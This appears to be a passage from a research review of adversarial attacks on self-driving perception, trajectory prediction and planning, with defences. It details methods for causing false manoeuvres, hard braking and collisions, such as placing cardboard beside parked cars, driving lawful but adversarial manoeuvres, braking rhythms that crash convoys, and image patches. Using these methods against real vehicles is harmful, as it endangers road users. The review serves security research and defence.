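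The adversarial paths tended to change acceleration often, so the study tried two defences: smoothing the paths and adding random deviations to the training data. Together they reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. A detector based on uneven acceleration caught 88% of adversarial paths and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. If one vehicle in 10,000 were attacking, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be genuine. Such a detector can trigger light smoothing, as in this study, but a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable.

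### Keeping the path drivable

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that some of these paths were impossible to drive. Limits taken from recorded traffic can be too loose because recorded positions contain errors. In the nuScenes dataset, the highest apparent acceleration is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can reach.

Their own attack changes the attacker's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. A standard model of vehicle motion then calculates the path, so the search can limit candidates to paths a real car could drive. Positions half a second apart are too sparse for estimating acceleration, so the method first reconstructs the original path in more detail.

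The next table shows results for AgentFormer, a prediction model that was using a map.

| Attack | ADE | Paths that break the steering limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 2.34 m | 10% |
| The same method with realistic limits | 1.88 m | 0% |
| *AdvDO*, latest state fixed | 2.23 m | 0% |
| *AdvDO*, starting state fixed | 3.39 m | 0% |

With realistic limits, the older attack hardly worked. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since each search here had 30 steps and the original had up to 100. But the *AdvDO* result shows that an attack can succeed without impossible driving. The attack was much weaker when it had to leave the latest state unchanged, as one would expect if forecasts depend heavily on the most recent movement.

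Cao and colleagues also used planning-aware measures, which give more weight to forecast errors that would change the planner's costs. They report increases of more than 50% in the general measures and 37% in the planning-aware ones. For AgentFormer with a map, the ADE rose by 85% and its planning-aware version by 49%. Much of the extra error was therefore relevant to planning, though some of it mattered little.

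They then connected the forecasts to two planners in 150 scenes. When the car followed a single six-second plan, a rule-based planner collided in 26 scenes and an optimising planner in 10. When the car replanned every half second, the numbers fell to 12 and 7. The optimising planner also left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and in 23 with it. The rule-based planner always stayed in its lane, so it never left the road but could not swerve to avoid a head-on collision. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so they could not brake to prevent a crash.

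This attacker knows the full prediction model and the future movements of every vehicle in the scene. A real attacker would have to guess those movements and then steer precisely enough to exploit them, so the results are best read as a measure of how badly a forecast can fail.

### Training the model on attacks

The main defence against such attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. If X is the recorded past, Y the true future and δ a change of at most ε metres, training looks for the model parameters θ that

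minimise over θ: the maximum over δ of the error between predict(X + δ) and Y

Adversarial training prepares a forecasting model for worst-case inputs by training it on attacks. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the standard version works badly for trajectory prediction. Many models randomly sample several possible futures, and this randomness makes it harder to work out how an attack should change the input. The attacks also change as the model learns, which makes training unstable, and the model becomes less accurate in normal traffic.

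The method computes each attack using the model's most likely sample. It trains the model on unaltered paths alongside the attacked ones, penalises large changes in the model's internal description of the scene, and adds realistic artificial paths to the training data. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) for AgentFormer under attacks of up to half a metre.

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
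|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m |
| Zhang and colleagues' random deviations and smoothing | 2.17 m | 4.14 m |
| The new method | 1.91 m | 2.73 m |

The new method reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the error on clean data by about 3%. When the researchers connected the model to a planner and attacked it over successive frames, the ordinary model led to 10 collisions and the new one to none.

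Even so, the error under attack was 47% higher than the ordinary model's error when not attacked. The results also count only the most accurate of five forecasts for each scene, so a low error means that at least one forecast was close to the truth. A cautious planner might still brake for one of the other four. The collision test is better evidence on this point, though 10 collisions are too few to show that the defence always works.

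### Cardboard around a parked car

Few drivers could follow a computed path to within a few tens of centimetres, and the path would also have to suit the victim's speed. Lou and colleagues avoided the need for precise driving by leaving the attacker's vehicle parked at the roadside and placing objects around it.

The objects add lidar points next to the car. The detection model can wrongly include these points in the car's outline, so the box it draws around the car shifts and turns. In samples from 100 recorded scenes, the centre of the box mostly moved by less than a metre in each direction, while the heading changed much more and sometimes reversed. If the box shifts and turns towards the road from one moment to the next, the prediction model can predict that the car is pulling out.

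The victim's speed matters because it determines where the car was when its lidar recorded the earlier views. To measure how much those views contribute, the researchers altered one of the five past states at a time and calculated the average distance between the forecast path and the victim's planned path. This distance was 6.3 metres without an attack. In AgentFormer, altering the oldest state reduced the distance only to 5.9 metres, while altering the latest reduced it to 3.9 metres. In Trajectron++, altering the latest state reduced it to 2.7 metres.

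They therefore designed the attack around a fixed point on the road. When the victim reaches that point, its lidar has the same view of the parked car and the objects at any speed. Only the earlier views, which matter less, vary with speed.

The method has two stages and works backwards from the forecast. The first stage searches for an error in the parked car's reported position and heading that would bring the forecast path as close as possible to the victim's planned path. It averages the result over a range of speeds and considers only errors similar to those that objects had caused in the samples. The second stage searches for object positions that produce this error. Splitting the search greatly reduces the work. With 400 queries to the driving software, the method did better than a brute-force search of object positions that used 2,000.

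### What the 63% counts

Lou and colleagues report a "collision rate of up to 63%", which is the share of forecast paths for the parked car that cross the victim's planned path at some future step. The parked car never moved and no vehicle collided, so these are false warnings of a collision. The attack reached 63%, its best result, with 2,000 queries in 100 nuScenes scenes.

With 100 queries, the attack also changed more than half of the victim's 400 driving plans to a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. A plan counted as a sudden brake or acceleration if it differed from the original by more than 2 metres lengthwise, and as a lane change if it differed by more than 1 metre sideways. These thresholds are fairly low, so some of the changes might have been uncomfortable rather than dangerous.

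These figures are for an attacker who knows the victim's models. When the researchers computed object positions using Trajectron++ and tested them on a car that used AgentFormer, the highest rate of crossing paths was 31%.

### The test car

For the physical test, the researchers parked a Tesla Model 3 and placed two A3-sized sheets of cardboard on tripods beside it. They had chosen the cardboard positions using data from a drive at 5 kilometres an hour. A test car with a lidar drove past, and the team ran the recorded data through the driving software. An attack counted as a success if it moved the planned path by more than a metre on average.

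| Cardboard positions | Parked car | Speed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | Left | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Left | 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Right | 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Right | 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Brute-force search | Left | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Brute-force search | Left | 10 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Random | Left | Not stated | 0 of 5 |
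| Random | Right | Not stated | 0 of 5 |

Cardboard at the chosen positions succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and randomly placed cardboard in none of 10, which is strong evidence that the choice of positions matters. Random placement sometimes produced a false path, but the path led away from the victim or did not move. The advantage over brute force is less certain, because the difference on the left side, nine successes in ten trials against six, could easily be chance.

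Small changes weakened the attack. Moving the cardboard 10 centimetres cut the attack's successes to three in five trials, and moving it 30 centimetres cut them to one. When the victim car drove a metre to either side of its expected line, the attack worked in two or three trials out of five. Doubling the speed to 10 kilometres an hour made no clear difference, but that is still only a jogging pace, so the trials do not show whether the attack would work at normal road speeds.

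The effect is also brief, because once the victim passes the chosen point, the distorted view becomes one of the older, less important ones. The victim may then drive on normally. All the tests used lidar alone, and cameras and radar would give a car other evidence that the parked car was not moving. Lou and colleagues suggest choosing objects whose shape and texture deceive several sensors at once, but they did not test this.

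They did test several defences on 400 attacked scenes:

| Defence | Forecasts that cross the victim's path |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 35% |
| Checking for impossible turns | 25% |
| Repeating perception five times with random changes | 18% |

The most effective defence also requires much more computing. The check for impossible turns is cheap. It compares each change of heading with the largest that a vehicle could make:

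Δh = v × Δt × tan(maximum steering angle) / wheelbase

Here v is the vehicle's speed. The check flagged only 44.5% of the attacked scenes, perhaps because the limit was loose. The researchers allowed a steering angle of up to 1 radian (57 degrees) and assumed a wheelbase of 2.5 metres. With these values, a vehicle that appears to move at 5 metres per second could turn about 89 degrees in half a second without being flagged. A parked car has a speed of zero and should not turn, but the system has to estimate its speed from the same distorted boxes.

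Adversarial training helped much less here than in the study by Cao and colleagues. The results are not directly comparable, because this study used a short period of extra training with a simpler method. The attacks also differed, since cardboard can reverse a car's apparent heading as well as shift its position.

### Attacks and predictors since 2025

Recent attacks require less knowledge of the target system and can work against cameras as well as lidar. Newer prediction models still make large errors under attack, but the size of these errors varies greatly with the model and the traffic.

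Researchers measure a forecast's error by comparing it with the vehicle's recorded future, but altering the vehicle's past can make that future impossible. For example, a car that was about to turn left might now be moving too fast or in the wrong direction to make the turn. The forecast then looks wrong because it does not match a future that could no longer happen. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by altering the future along with the past, so that the two remain consistent.

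The same method also produces the opposite deception, in which the attacker drives into the victim's path but the forecast shows the two cars missing each other. The victim gets no warning of the collision, but the attacker has to be willing to crash too.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced what the attacker needs to know about the model. The attacker needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether an altered path makes the forecast wrong enough. The method starts with a large change that works, then shrinks it step by step while checking that it still works, much like Sadeghi and colleagues' search for small perception errors.

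The attack made a vehicle appear to begin a false manoeuvre in 76% to 81% of cases when the model had no map, and in 41% when it had one. Attacks aimed at reducing overall accuracy increased the average displacement error (ADE) by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. A driver could not easily search for such a path on the road, because the search takes up to 1,000 queries per scene and each query requires seeing the model's forecast. An attacker would have to find the path beforehand on a copy of the model, then drive it. The tests used Trajectron++ (2020) and GRIP++ (2019) and did not include a planner.

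*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based successor to the cardboard attack. The attacker covers a vehicle with a fixed pattern. As the victim car drives past, its camera views the pattern from a changing angle, and its detection model places the patterned vehicle a little further from its true position in each frame. For instance, errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 metres at half-second intervals would look like a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second. The tracking and prediction models then treat the patterned vehicle as cutting in.

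This attack depends on differences between viewing angles, whereas earlier adversarial patches had to work equally well from every angle. In tests on 220 nuScenes scenarios with three detection models, it caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. It worked better at close range, in bright light and at low relative speed.

That figure counts braking decisions, while Lou and colleagues' 63% counts crossing paths, so the two aren't comparable. The researchers added the pattern to recorded images by computer, so the result doesn't show how well a painted vehicle would work on the road. For the rarer scenario types, they also tested the pattern on the same scene they had used to compute it, which makes success easier. Ju and colleagues argue that end-to-end planners also depend on consistent perception over time, but they tested only systems with separate stages.

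Evidence about newer prediction models comes mainly from a group at Delft University of Technology. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for comparing models under the same conditions and reports that current ones are vulnerable to targeted attacks and to traffic that differs from their training data. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests that defence on Trajectron++ and on ADAPT, a model from 2023.

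In randomised smoothing, the system makes N copies of a vehicle's past path, adds small random changes ε to each, and averages the forecasts:

smoothed forecast = (1/N) × Σ predict(X + εᵢ)

Random changes can disrupt an attack, as they did with the small perception errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found. The researchers used 20 copies and did not need to retrain the model. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) with and without attacks of up to 1 metre, using the smoothing setting that worked most consistently for each model.

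| Traffic | Model | No attack | No attack, smoothed | Attack | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns in a driving simulator | Trajectron++ | 0.47 m | 0.47 m | 2.06 m | 2.02 m |
| Left turns in a driving simulator | ADAPT | 1.17 m | 1.16 m | 2.95 m | 1.43 m |
| German roundabouts | Trajectron++ | 0.12 m | 0.34 m | 6.34 m | 2.71 m |
| German roundabouts | ADAPT | 0.54 m | 0.49 m | 0.75 m | 0.57 m |

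At the roundabouts, the newer model was far more robust than the older one, even without smoothing, but in the left turns its error under attack was larger than the older model's. A newer design can therefore help a lot in one kind of traffic without being safer in general.

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all four cases, but by only 4 centimetres for Trajectron++ in the left turns. At the roundabouts, it also nearly tripled that model's error in normal traffic, to 0.34 metres, which is still small. Retraining the model with random changes to its acceleration and steering worked better at the roundabouts, with an error of 1.10 metres under attack and 0.38 metres without. An attacker who knows about the smoothing and computes the path against the averaged forecast would be a harder test.

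## Lawful driving by another car that causes a crash

A driver can make a self-driving car crash without touching it, falsifying its data or breaking an obvious traffic rule. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents ACERO, a tool that searches for such manoeuvres in simulation. The attacker drives near the self-driving car and tries to make it hit something else, such as a third car, a pedestrian or a wall.

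The researchers point to a video in which a Tesla on Autopilot steered off the road as another car passed it, and its driver had to take over. The other driver looked aggressive or inconsiderate but not malicious. Someone who deliberately copied the manoeuvre could plausibly deny any harmful intent.

The attacker in the study knows which driving software the victim's car runs and measures the car's speed and position with ordinary sensors. They work out the manoeuvre in a simulator, then drive it by hand or program another self-driving car to do it.

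### Safety requirements with a margin

ACERO needs a way to tell whether a manoeuvre is bringing the victim closer to a crash. Its main measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current speed:

time to collision = distance between them / speed at which the gap is closing

Suppose the victim drives at 15 metres per second, 24 metres behind a third car doing 9. The gap closes at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. Song and colleagues write the requirement for following another car as

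always: time to collision > τ

where τ is the time a person needs to react plus the time the car needs to stop at full braking. If these are 1 and 2 seconds, τ is 3 and the victim meets the requirement with a margin of 4 − 3 = 1 second. If the attacker's driving keeps the victim from slowing down until the gap is 12 metres, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the margin is −1. The victim has then violated the requirement.

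A negative margin does not make a crash certain. In this example the victim only has to slow to 9 metres per second, which takes less time than stopping. The margin is useful because it changes gradually, so the search can use it to measure progress long before a collision.

The researchers derived seven requirements from US federal safety standards. Five use time to collision with the car ahead, stationary obstacles, vehicles that cut in, oncoming vehicles, and pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The other two require the victim to stay in its lane and out of forbidden areas such as pavements. Their margin is the distance in metres to the nearest place the victim must not enter.

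### Seven constraints on the attacker

Without limits, the search would soon discover that the attacker can simply ram the victim. ACERO therefore rejects any manoeuvre in which the attacker breaks one of seven constraints:

- It obeys traffic signals, signs and speed limits.
- It stays on the correct side of the road.
- It never brakes and accelerates at the same time.
- It uses no more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering.
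- It touches nobody.
- It keeps a safe distance from a vehicle in front.
- It keeps a safe distance when changing lanes.

At each step, ACERO divides the area the attacker could reach next into a grid and picks one driving command for each cell. It tries every command in the simulator, discards those that break a constraint, and keeps the one that lowers the victim's margin most. If several lower it equally, it chooses the one that leaves the attacker closest to the victim. It then concentrates on commands that continue the same change in relative position, such as moving further left and forward if that reduced the margin.

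Each trial has to start from the same situation, but the driving software keeps earlier camera images in memory, so jumping back one step would leave images from the abandoned trial there. ACERO instead restarts the whole scene and replays every earlier command, which is slow but keeps the victim's behaviour consistent.

A search that obeyed the constraints but ignored the margin succeeded less often than ACERO, whose overall success rate was 4.9%. Song and colleagues report a rate of 1.4% for this search, but their count of 16 successes in 700 runs gives 2.3%. Following the margin therefore made success roughly two to three and a half times as likely.

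### What the attacks achieved

The tests used openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14, both now old versions, in the CARLA simulator. They covered 14 scenes, two for each requirement. One scene in each pair had default weather and only the road users it needed, and the other had extra traffic and varied weather. The attacker succeeded in 341 of the 7,000 runs (500 runs per scene).

| Requirement | Software | Violations in 1,000 runs | Collisions | Distinct groups |
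|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 101 | 10 | 5 |
| Follow the car ahead | openpilot | 118 | 118 | 8 |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary obstacles | Autoware | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Vehicles that cut in | Autoware | 57 | 57 | 4 |
| Oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 22 | 22 | 5 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists, animals | Autoware | 29 | 29 | 3 |

The attacker succeeded 219 times (11%) against openpilot and 122 times (2.4%) against Autoware. These rates do not show which software is safer, because the two systems had to meet different requirements. Of the 341 violations, 250 (73.3%) ended in a collision. In the other 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything. Many of the manoeuvres were similar, and the researchers sorted them into 28 groups by the shape of the attacker's path.

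Autoware never entered a forbidden area because it planned its route before setting off and did not change it. This protects it against a car that tries to make it drive onto a pavement, but would be a handicap on a blocked street.

### A bend hidden for a second

In one attack, the victim's car starts at 36 kilometres an hour, with openpilot keeping it in its lane and at a set distance behind the attacker's car. The attacker brakes, so the victim's car brakes too. The attacker then speeds up and follows the road as it bends right. The attacker's car has blocked the victim's camera for about a second, and openpilot fails to recognise the bend. The victim's car continues straight, mounts the pavement and hits a concrete wall.

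A second is long enough to matter. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 8.3 metres in that time. If the bend has a radius of 30 metres and the car goes straight on, it ends up about

8.3² / (2 × 30) ≈ 1.2 metres

off its line. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have noticed the bend earlier, remembered it, and driven more cautiously while the view was blocked. This version of openpilot kept only a short history of camera images. A person is also supposed to supervise openpilot, but the simulated car had nobody ready to take the wheel.

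### Perception or planning

The researchers traced each of the 28 groups to a cause by examining the driving logs.

| Cause | openpilot | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker blocked the victim's view | 7 | 6 |
| Perception error with a clear view | 6 | 4 |
| Planning error with correct perception | 0 | 5 |

Perception errors here include wrong forecasts, which are usually classed as trajectory prediction errors. In one case, a police car stood in the victim's path at a crossroads. The attacker pretended to cut in, then steered round the police car. The victim's software, Autoware, had identified both vehicles correctly, but it applied its forecast of the attacker's turn to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would move out of the way, and the victim drove into it. Without the attacker, the victim stopped normally.

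Three of the five planning errors came from one setting. Its default value of zero made Autoware's planner skip a step that slows the car for an obstacle ahead. When the researchers changed the value to 3 and repeated one of these attacks with the same commands, the victim car avoided the crash. The other two errors, both involving oncoming vehicles, exposed a planning flaw beyond this setting.

The planner is arguably also at fault in the 13 groups with a blocked view. Song and colleagues suggest more sensors, since one car can't easily block front and side cameras at once. But human drivers often can't see past a lorry, so they drop back. A planner that slowed down when its view was blocked would withstand many of these attacks without an extra camera, though any large vehicle could then delay it.

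### Repeating the manoeuvre on a road

To imitate a human attacker's mistakes, the researchers took one attack from each group and changed every command by a random amount of up to 5%. About a quarter of the repeats still succeeded. When they replayed the attacks unchanged in 14 kinds of weather, 37% worked against openpilot and 23% against Autoware.

A one-in-four chance of success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Five independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75⁵), and a failed attempt could pass for ordinary bad driving. However, some attempts fail because the attacker crashes, which was the main reason the success rate fell in rain and at sunset.

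The simulated victims also lacked automatic emergency braking, which would probably have prevented some of the collisions. Song and colleagues reply that such systems are tested mainly for forward collisions, often miss pedestrians and cyclists, and can cause a rear-end crash by braking suddenly. These weaknesses suggest that some attacks would still succeed, but nobody has measured how many.

"Lawful" here means only that the attacker commits no violation that a traffic camera would normally catch. ACERO checks that the attacker obeys signals, signs and speed limits and keeps to the correct side of the road, because those rules vary little between countries. Many places also prohibit careless or inconsiderate driving, and a court might rule against someone who repeatedly pretends to cut in.

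### Braking that makes the cars behind collide

Later work on adaptive cruise control shows that an attacker can cause a crash between two other cars just by speeding up and slowing down. In the simulations by Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, the attacker leads a line of four cars on a straight motorway. The cars behind accelerate according to

acceleration = K₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + K₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

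where K₁ and K₂ set how strongly the car responds. If the leader brakes, the next car has to brake a moment later, and the one after that later still. The attacker looks for a rhythm that makes two of the followers collide while the first of them stays clear of the attacker's own bumper.

The attack consists of a throttle or brake command every six seconds, with smooth changes in between. The search chooses each new attempt using a statistical model built from the results of earlier ones. It made 100 attempts at each combination of speed and distance, and found 1,840 successful attacks on lines already at speed and 1,594 on lines starting from rest.

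When the cars started from rest, the attacker typically braked, accelerated hard so that the others sped up to follow, then braked hard again. When the line was already at speed, the attacker first pulled ahead to gain room, then braked. Most successful attacks occurred when the cars' target spacing was 7 to 9 metres. In earlier tests with fixed braking patterns, the attacker was usually hit from behind when the spacing was shorter.

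Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend a gap of at least 11 metres, especially at lower speeds. At 20 metres per second, the lowest speed they tested, that is only 0.55 seconds, while drivers are often told to keep about two seconds, or 40 metres. The attack therefore matters more for cars that deliberately travel in tight convoys than for a single robotaxi. The researchers tested their own controller, not a commercial one.

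Malicious drivers can also cause crashes between human drivers, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues argue that an attack that works on one automated car should work on every car with the same software. They add that the attacker can be more confident that an automated car behind will stop in time, whereas a human driver is less predictable and may well hit the attacker. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker with much the same aim, which learns by trial and error to keep to its lane and make the other car fail without colliding itself.

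### Training a planner on attacks

Developers can use adversarial training to improve a planner as well as a forecast. The attacks are then dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles.

The attackers in the two studies below do not have to drive lawfully or avoid the victim, so the results concern dangerous driving in general and do not show how well a trained planner would resist ACERO's more discreet attacker.

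Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, started with Plan-R1, a learned planner with its own model of how surrounding traffic moves. They turned this traffic model into an opponent by making at most two vehicles in each scene attackers. They credited each attacker according to how the planner's score changed when they replayed the scene with that vehicle driving normally. They then froze the attackers and trained the planner against them. Training the attackers and the planner at the same time took more than twice as much computing and failed in one of three runs.

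The table gives closed-loop scores on two benchmarks, nuPlan and InterPlan, where higher is better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, difficult scenes, other vehicles replay recordings | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, other vehicles react | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan, rare and difficult interactions | 34.89 | 40.70 |
| Difficult scenes with simulated normal traffic | 75.86 | 77.67 |
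| The same scenes with trained attackers | 71.71 | 74.53 |

Training raised the score by 2.8 points under attack and by 1.8 points in normal traffic on the same scenes. Most of the gain was therefore a general improvement in difficult scenes, and only about one point was specific to attacks.

Overall scores in ordinary driving did not fall, but on difficult scenes with normal traffic, the progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6 and the comfort score from 99.3 to 95.2, while the score for avoiding collisions rose from 89.2 to 93.4. The planner had become safer partly by driving more slowly or waiting longer. The training penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour in normal traffic. When Nie and colleagues removed this penalty, the score on random scenes fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below the planner's score before the training.

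### Attacks tailored to one planner

An end-to-end planner that works from camera images is harder to attack this way, because every attempt needs new video. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, estimate that 50 attacks would take about 4,300 GPU hours. They avoided most of this computation by building a fast copy of each planner. The copy keeps the part that chooses the path, but replaces the part that interprets images with a small network that reads the true positions of vehicles and lanes.

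The search can then calculate how a small change in the attacker's steering or acceleration would affect the victim's path, and it takes only about 30 hours. The researchers generated video only for the 50 attacks they kept, paired each attack with a safe escape path, and trained the real planner to follow that path. They did this for two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

| Measure | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after | DiffusionDrive before | DiffusionDrive after |
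|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in dangerous scenes, closed-loop | 28.0% | 12.2% | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| Collisions in ordinary recorded driving, open-loop | 0.094% | 0.088% | 0.079% | 0.071% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.609 m | 0.668 m | 0.574 m | 0.580 m |

Fifty scenes roughly halved the collision rate, with almost no visible harm to ordinary driving. The evidence about ordinary driving is weaker than the evidence about collisions, though, because it comes from an open-loop test, which can't show whether the planner would brake needlessly and hold up traffic. Seyam and colleagues also found that results on a different open-loop test did not track safety in closed-loop driving.

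Training on attacks helped more when the attacks were designed for the planner being trained. When DiffusionDrive trained on attacks designed for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell only to 30.8%. Most attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking. An attacker who has studied one company's planner may therefore need to design new attacks for another's.

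The copies missed nearly half of the collisions that the real planners had in ordinary recorded scenes, so they probably missed some attacks too. The researchers also did not run a new search against the trained planners, so the results don't show whether an attacker could quickly find other weaknesses.

Before training, the planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its crashes. This seems to contradict ACERO's results, in which only five of 28 groups were planning errors, but ACERO's attacker often hid something, while the threat was visible in most of these dangerous scenes. The vehicle also counted as detected even if the system found it only half of the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The system could still have misjudged the vehicle's speed or where it was going.

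### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that rewards collisions tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when a car swerves into the victim's path two metres ahead. Counting these crashes makes an attack look more revealing than it is. ACERO's constraints reduce the problem by keeping the attacker at a distance, but they do not test whether a good driver could have avoided the crash. In one of its attacks, the attacker cuts in from a patch of sun glare on a wet motorway, where a human driver might have crashed too.

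Unavoidable crashes also hinder training. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* that the planner can't learn which action was better if it receives the same large penalty whatever it does. It may learn only to drive timidly everywhere. They call a scene solvable if at least one possible driver could get through it safely. Since nobody can test every possible driver, they test scenes with a rule-based expert that perceives everything perfectly and knows how the other vehicles will move. They then train the attack generator to favor scenes the expert survives. Combined with a method for choosing scenes suited to the planner's current ability, this reduced the number of training steps by up to 40.6%.

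An expert that knows the future can begin to brake before the attack starts, so its success does not prove that an ordinary driver could have avoided the crash. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of avoidable in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. The victim must keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. A scene is avoidable if, from that moment, some drivable path stays on the road and avoids every collision except being hit from behind. The search for this path still uses the attacker's later movements, so they also check whether a fixed braking response would have prevented the crash.

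Other studies use simpler tests. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop:

stopping distance = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second), this gives 16.3 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time. Adding one second would raise the distance to 30.2 metres, so the test labels as avoidable some crashes that few people could have prevented. The paper describes a positive result as only weak evidence of a flaw that developers could correct.

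*RiskStage* (2026) keeps an attack only if the victim would crash on its recorded path and, after the attacker starts to move, still has a feasible response that also avoids the surrounding traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) instead uses a learned estimate of where a safe response remains possible, so its check is only as reliable as that estimate. Seyam and colleagues allow a one-second reaction and reject any scene in which no path clears the attacker by 4 metres, which excluded 15% of their attacks. That rule probably discards some survivable scenes, since cars in neighbouring lanes routinely pass closer than 4 metres.

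Another weakness of all tests that start timing when the attack becomes visible is that they do not assess the victim's earlier driving. Suppose the victim is following another car at 50 kilometres an hour when that car moves aside, revealing a stopped vehicle 12 metres beyond its rear bumper. With a one-second reaction and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, the victim needs 28.7 metres to stop. It crashes if it was following one second behind, which leaves 25.9 metres, but stops easily if it was two seconds behind, which leaves 39.8 metres.

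Once the stopped vehicle appears, braking cannot prevent the first crash, and a filter might discard the scene if there is also no room to swerve. But the planner chose the following gap that made the crash unavoidable. When Zeng and colleagues trained a planner on their generated scenes, the size of the improvement also depended on the time gap that the example responses kept from the car ahead, not on the method that generated the attacks.

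## Images and signs that change the path of a camera-driven planner

An attacker can change the path of a camera-driven car without driving near it. A pattern on another vehicle, a light beside the road or a few printed words may be enough. The effect depends on how the planner turns images into a path. In many recent end-to-end planners, the last step is choosing a path from a list.

### How a planner chooses among candidate paths

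If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a planner that learns to produce one average path may drive straight into it. Many end-to-end planners avoid this by starting with a fixed set of candidate paths, such as braking, keeping straight or moving left. A neural network turns the camera images into numerical features arranged like a view from above. One or more further networks, called scoring heads, use these features to give each candidate v a score ℓᵥ. The planner follows the candidate with the highest score.

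In this design, a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the path. Suppose braking behind a stopped van scores 2.0 and driving on scores 1.8. An altered image that lowers the first score and raises the second by just over 0.1 each reverses their order, and the car drives into the van. *Off the Rails*, which introduces an attack called DERAIL, argues that such gaps are small in practice. It also notes that the tested planners do not check the chosen path afterwards, so the scoring heads are the only safeguard.

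An attacker who searches for a harmful image has a problem, because raising the lower score from 1.8 to 1.9 does not change the chosen path. DERAIL therefore steers its search by a weighted blend of all the candidates. Slightly simplified, the blend is

blended path = Σ wᵥ × (candidate path v), where wᵥ = exp(ℓᵥ) / Σ exp(ℓ)

In the example, the weights are 55% for braking and 45% for driving on. If the lower score rises to 1.9, the weights become 52% and 48%. This moves the blended path slightly, which gives the search a measure of its progress. The planner itself still picks a single candidate.

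### Altered camera images

DERAIL is a white-box attack. The search pushes the blended path towards driving straight ahead too fast, drifting to the edge of the road, and braking suddenly.

One attack changes every pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each colour, which a person would hardly notice. It requires access to the car's camera feed. The other attack puts an adversarial patch on the nearest vehicle. The patch covers half the vehicle's height and half its width and is plainly visible, and the same patch has to work for a whole recorded drive.

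The tests used NAVSIM, whose driving score for each scene is

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction)

The first two terms are 0 or 1, so a single collision that is the car's fault makes the score zero. A perfect drive scores 1. The table shows the results of the pixel changes.

| Planner | Candidate paths | Score, clean | Score, attacked | Collisions, clean | Collisions, attacked | Left the road, attacked |
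|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 10.5% |

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense have separate scoring heads that predict collisions and departures from the road. These heads did not protect GTRS-Aug, probably because they all use the same altered features. GTRS-Dense did better but still crashed in a quarter of the scenes.

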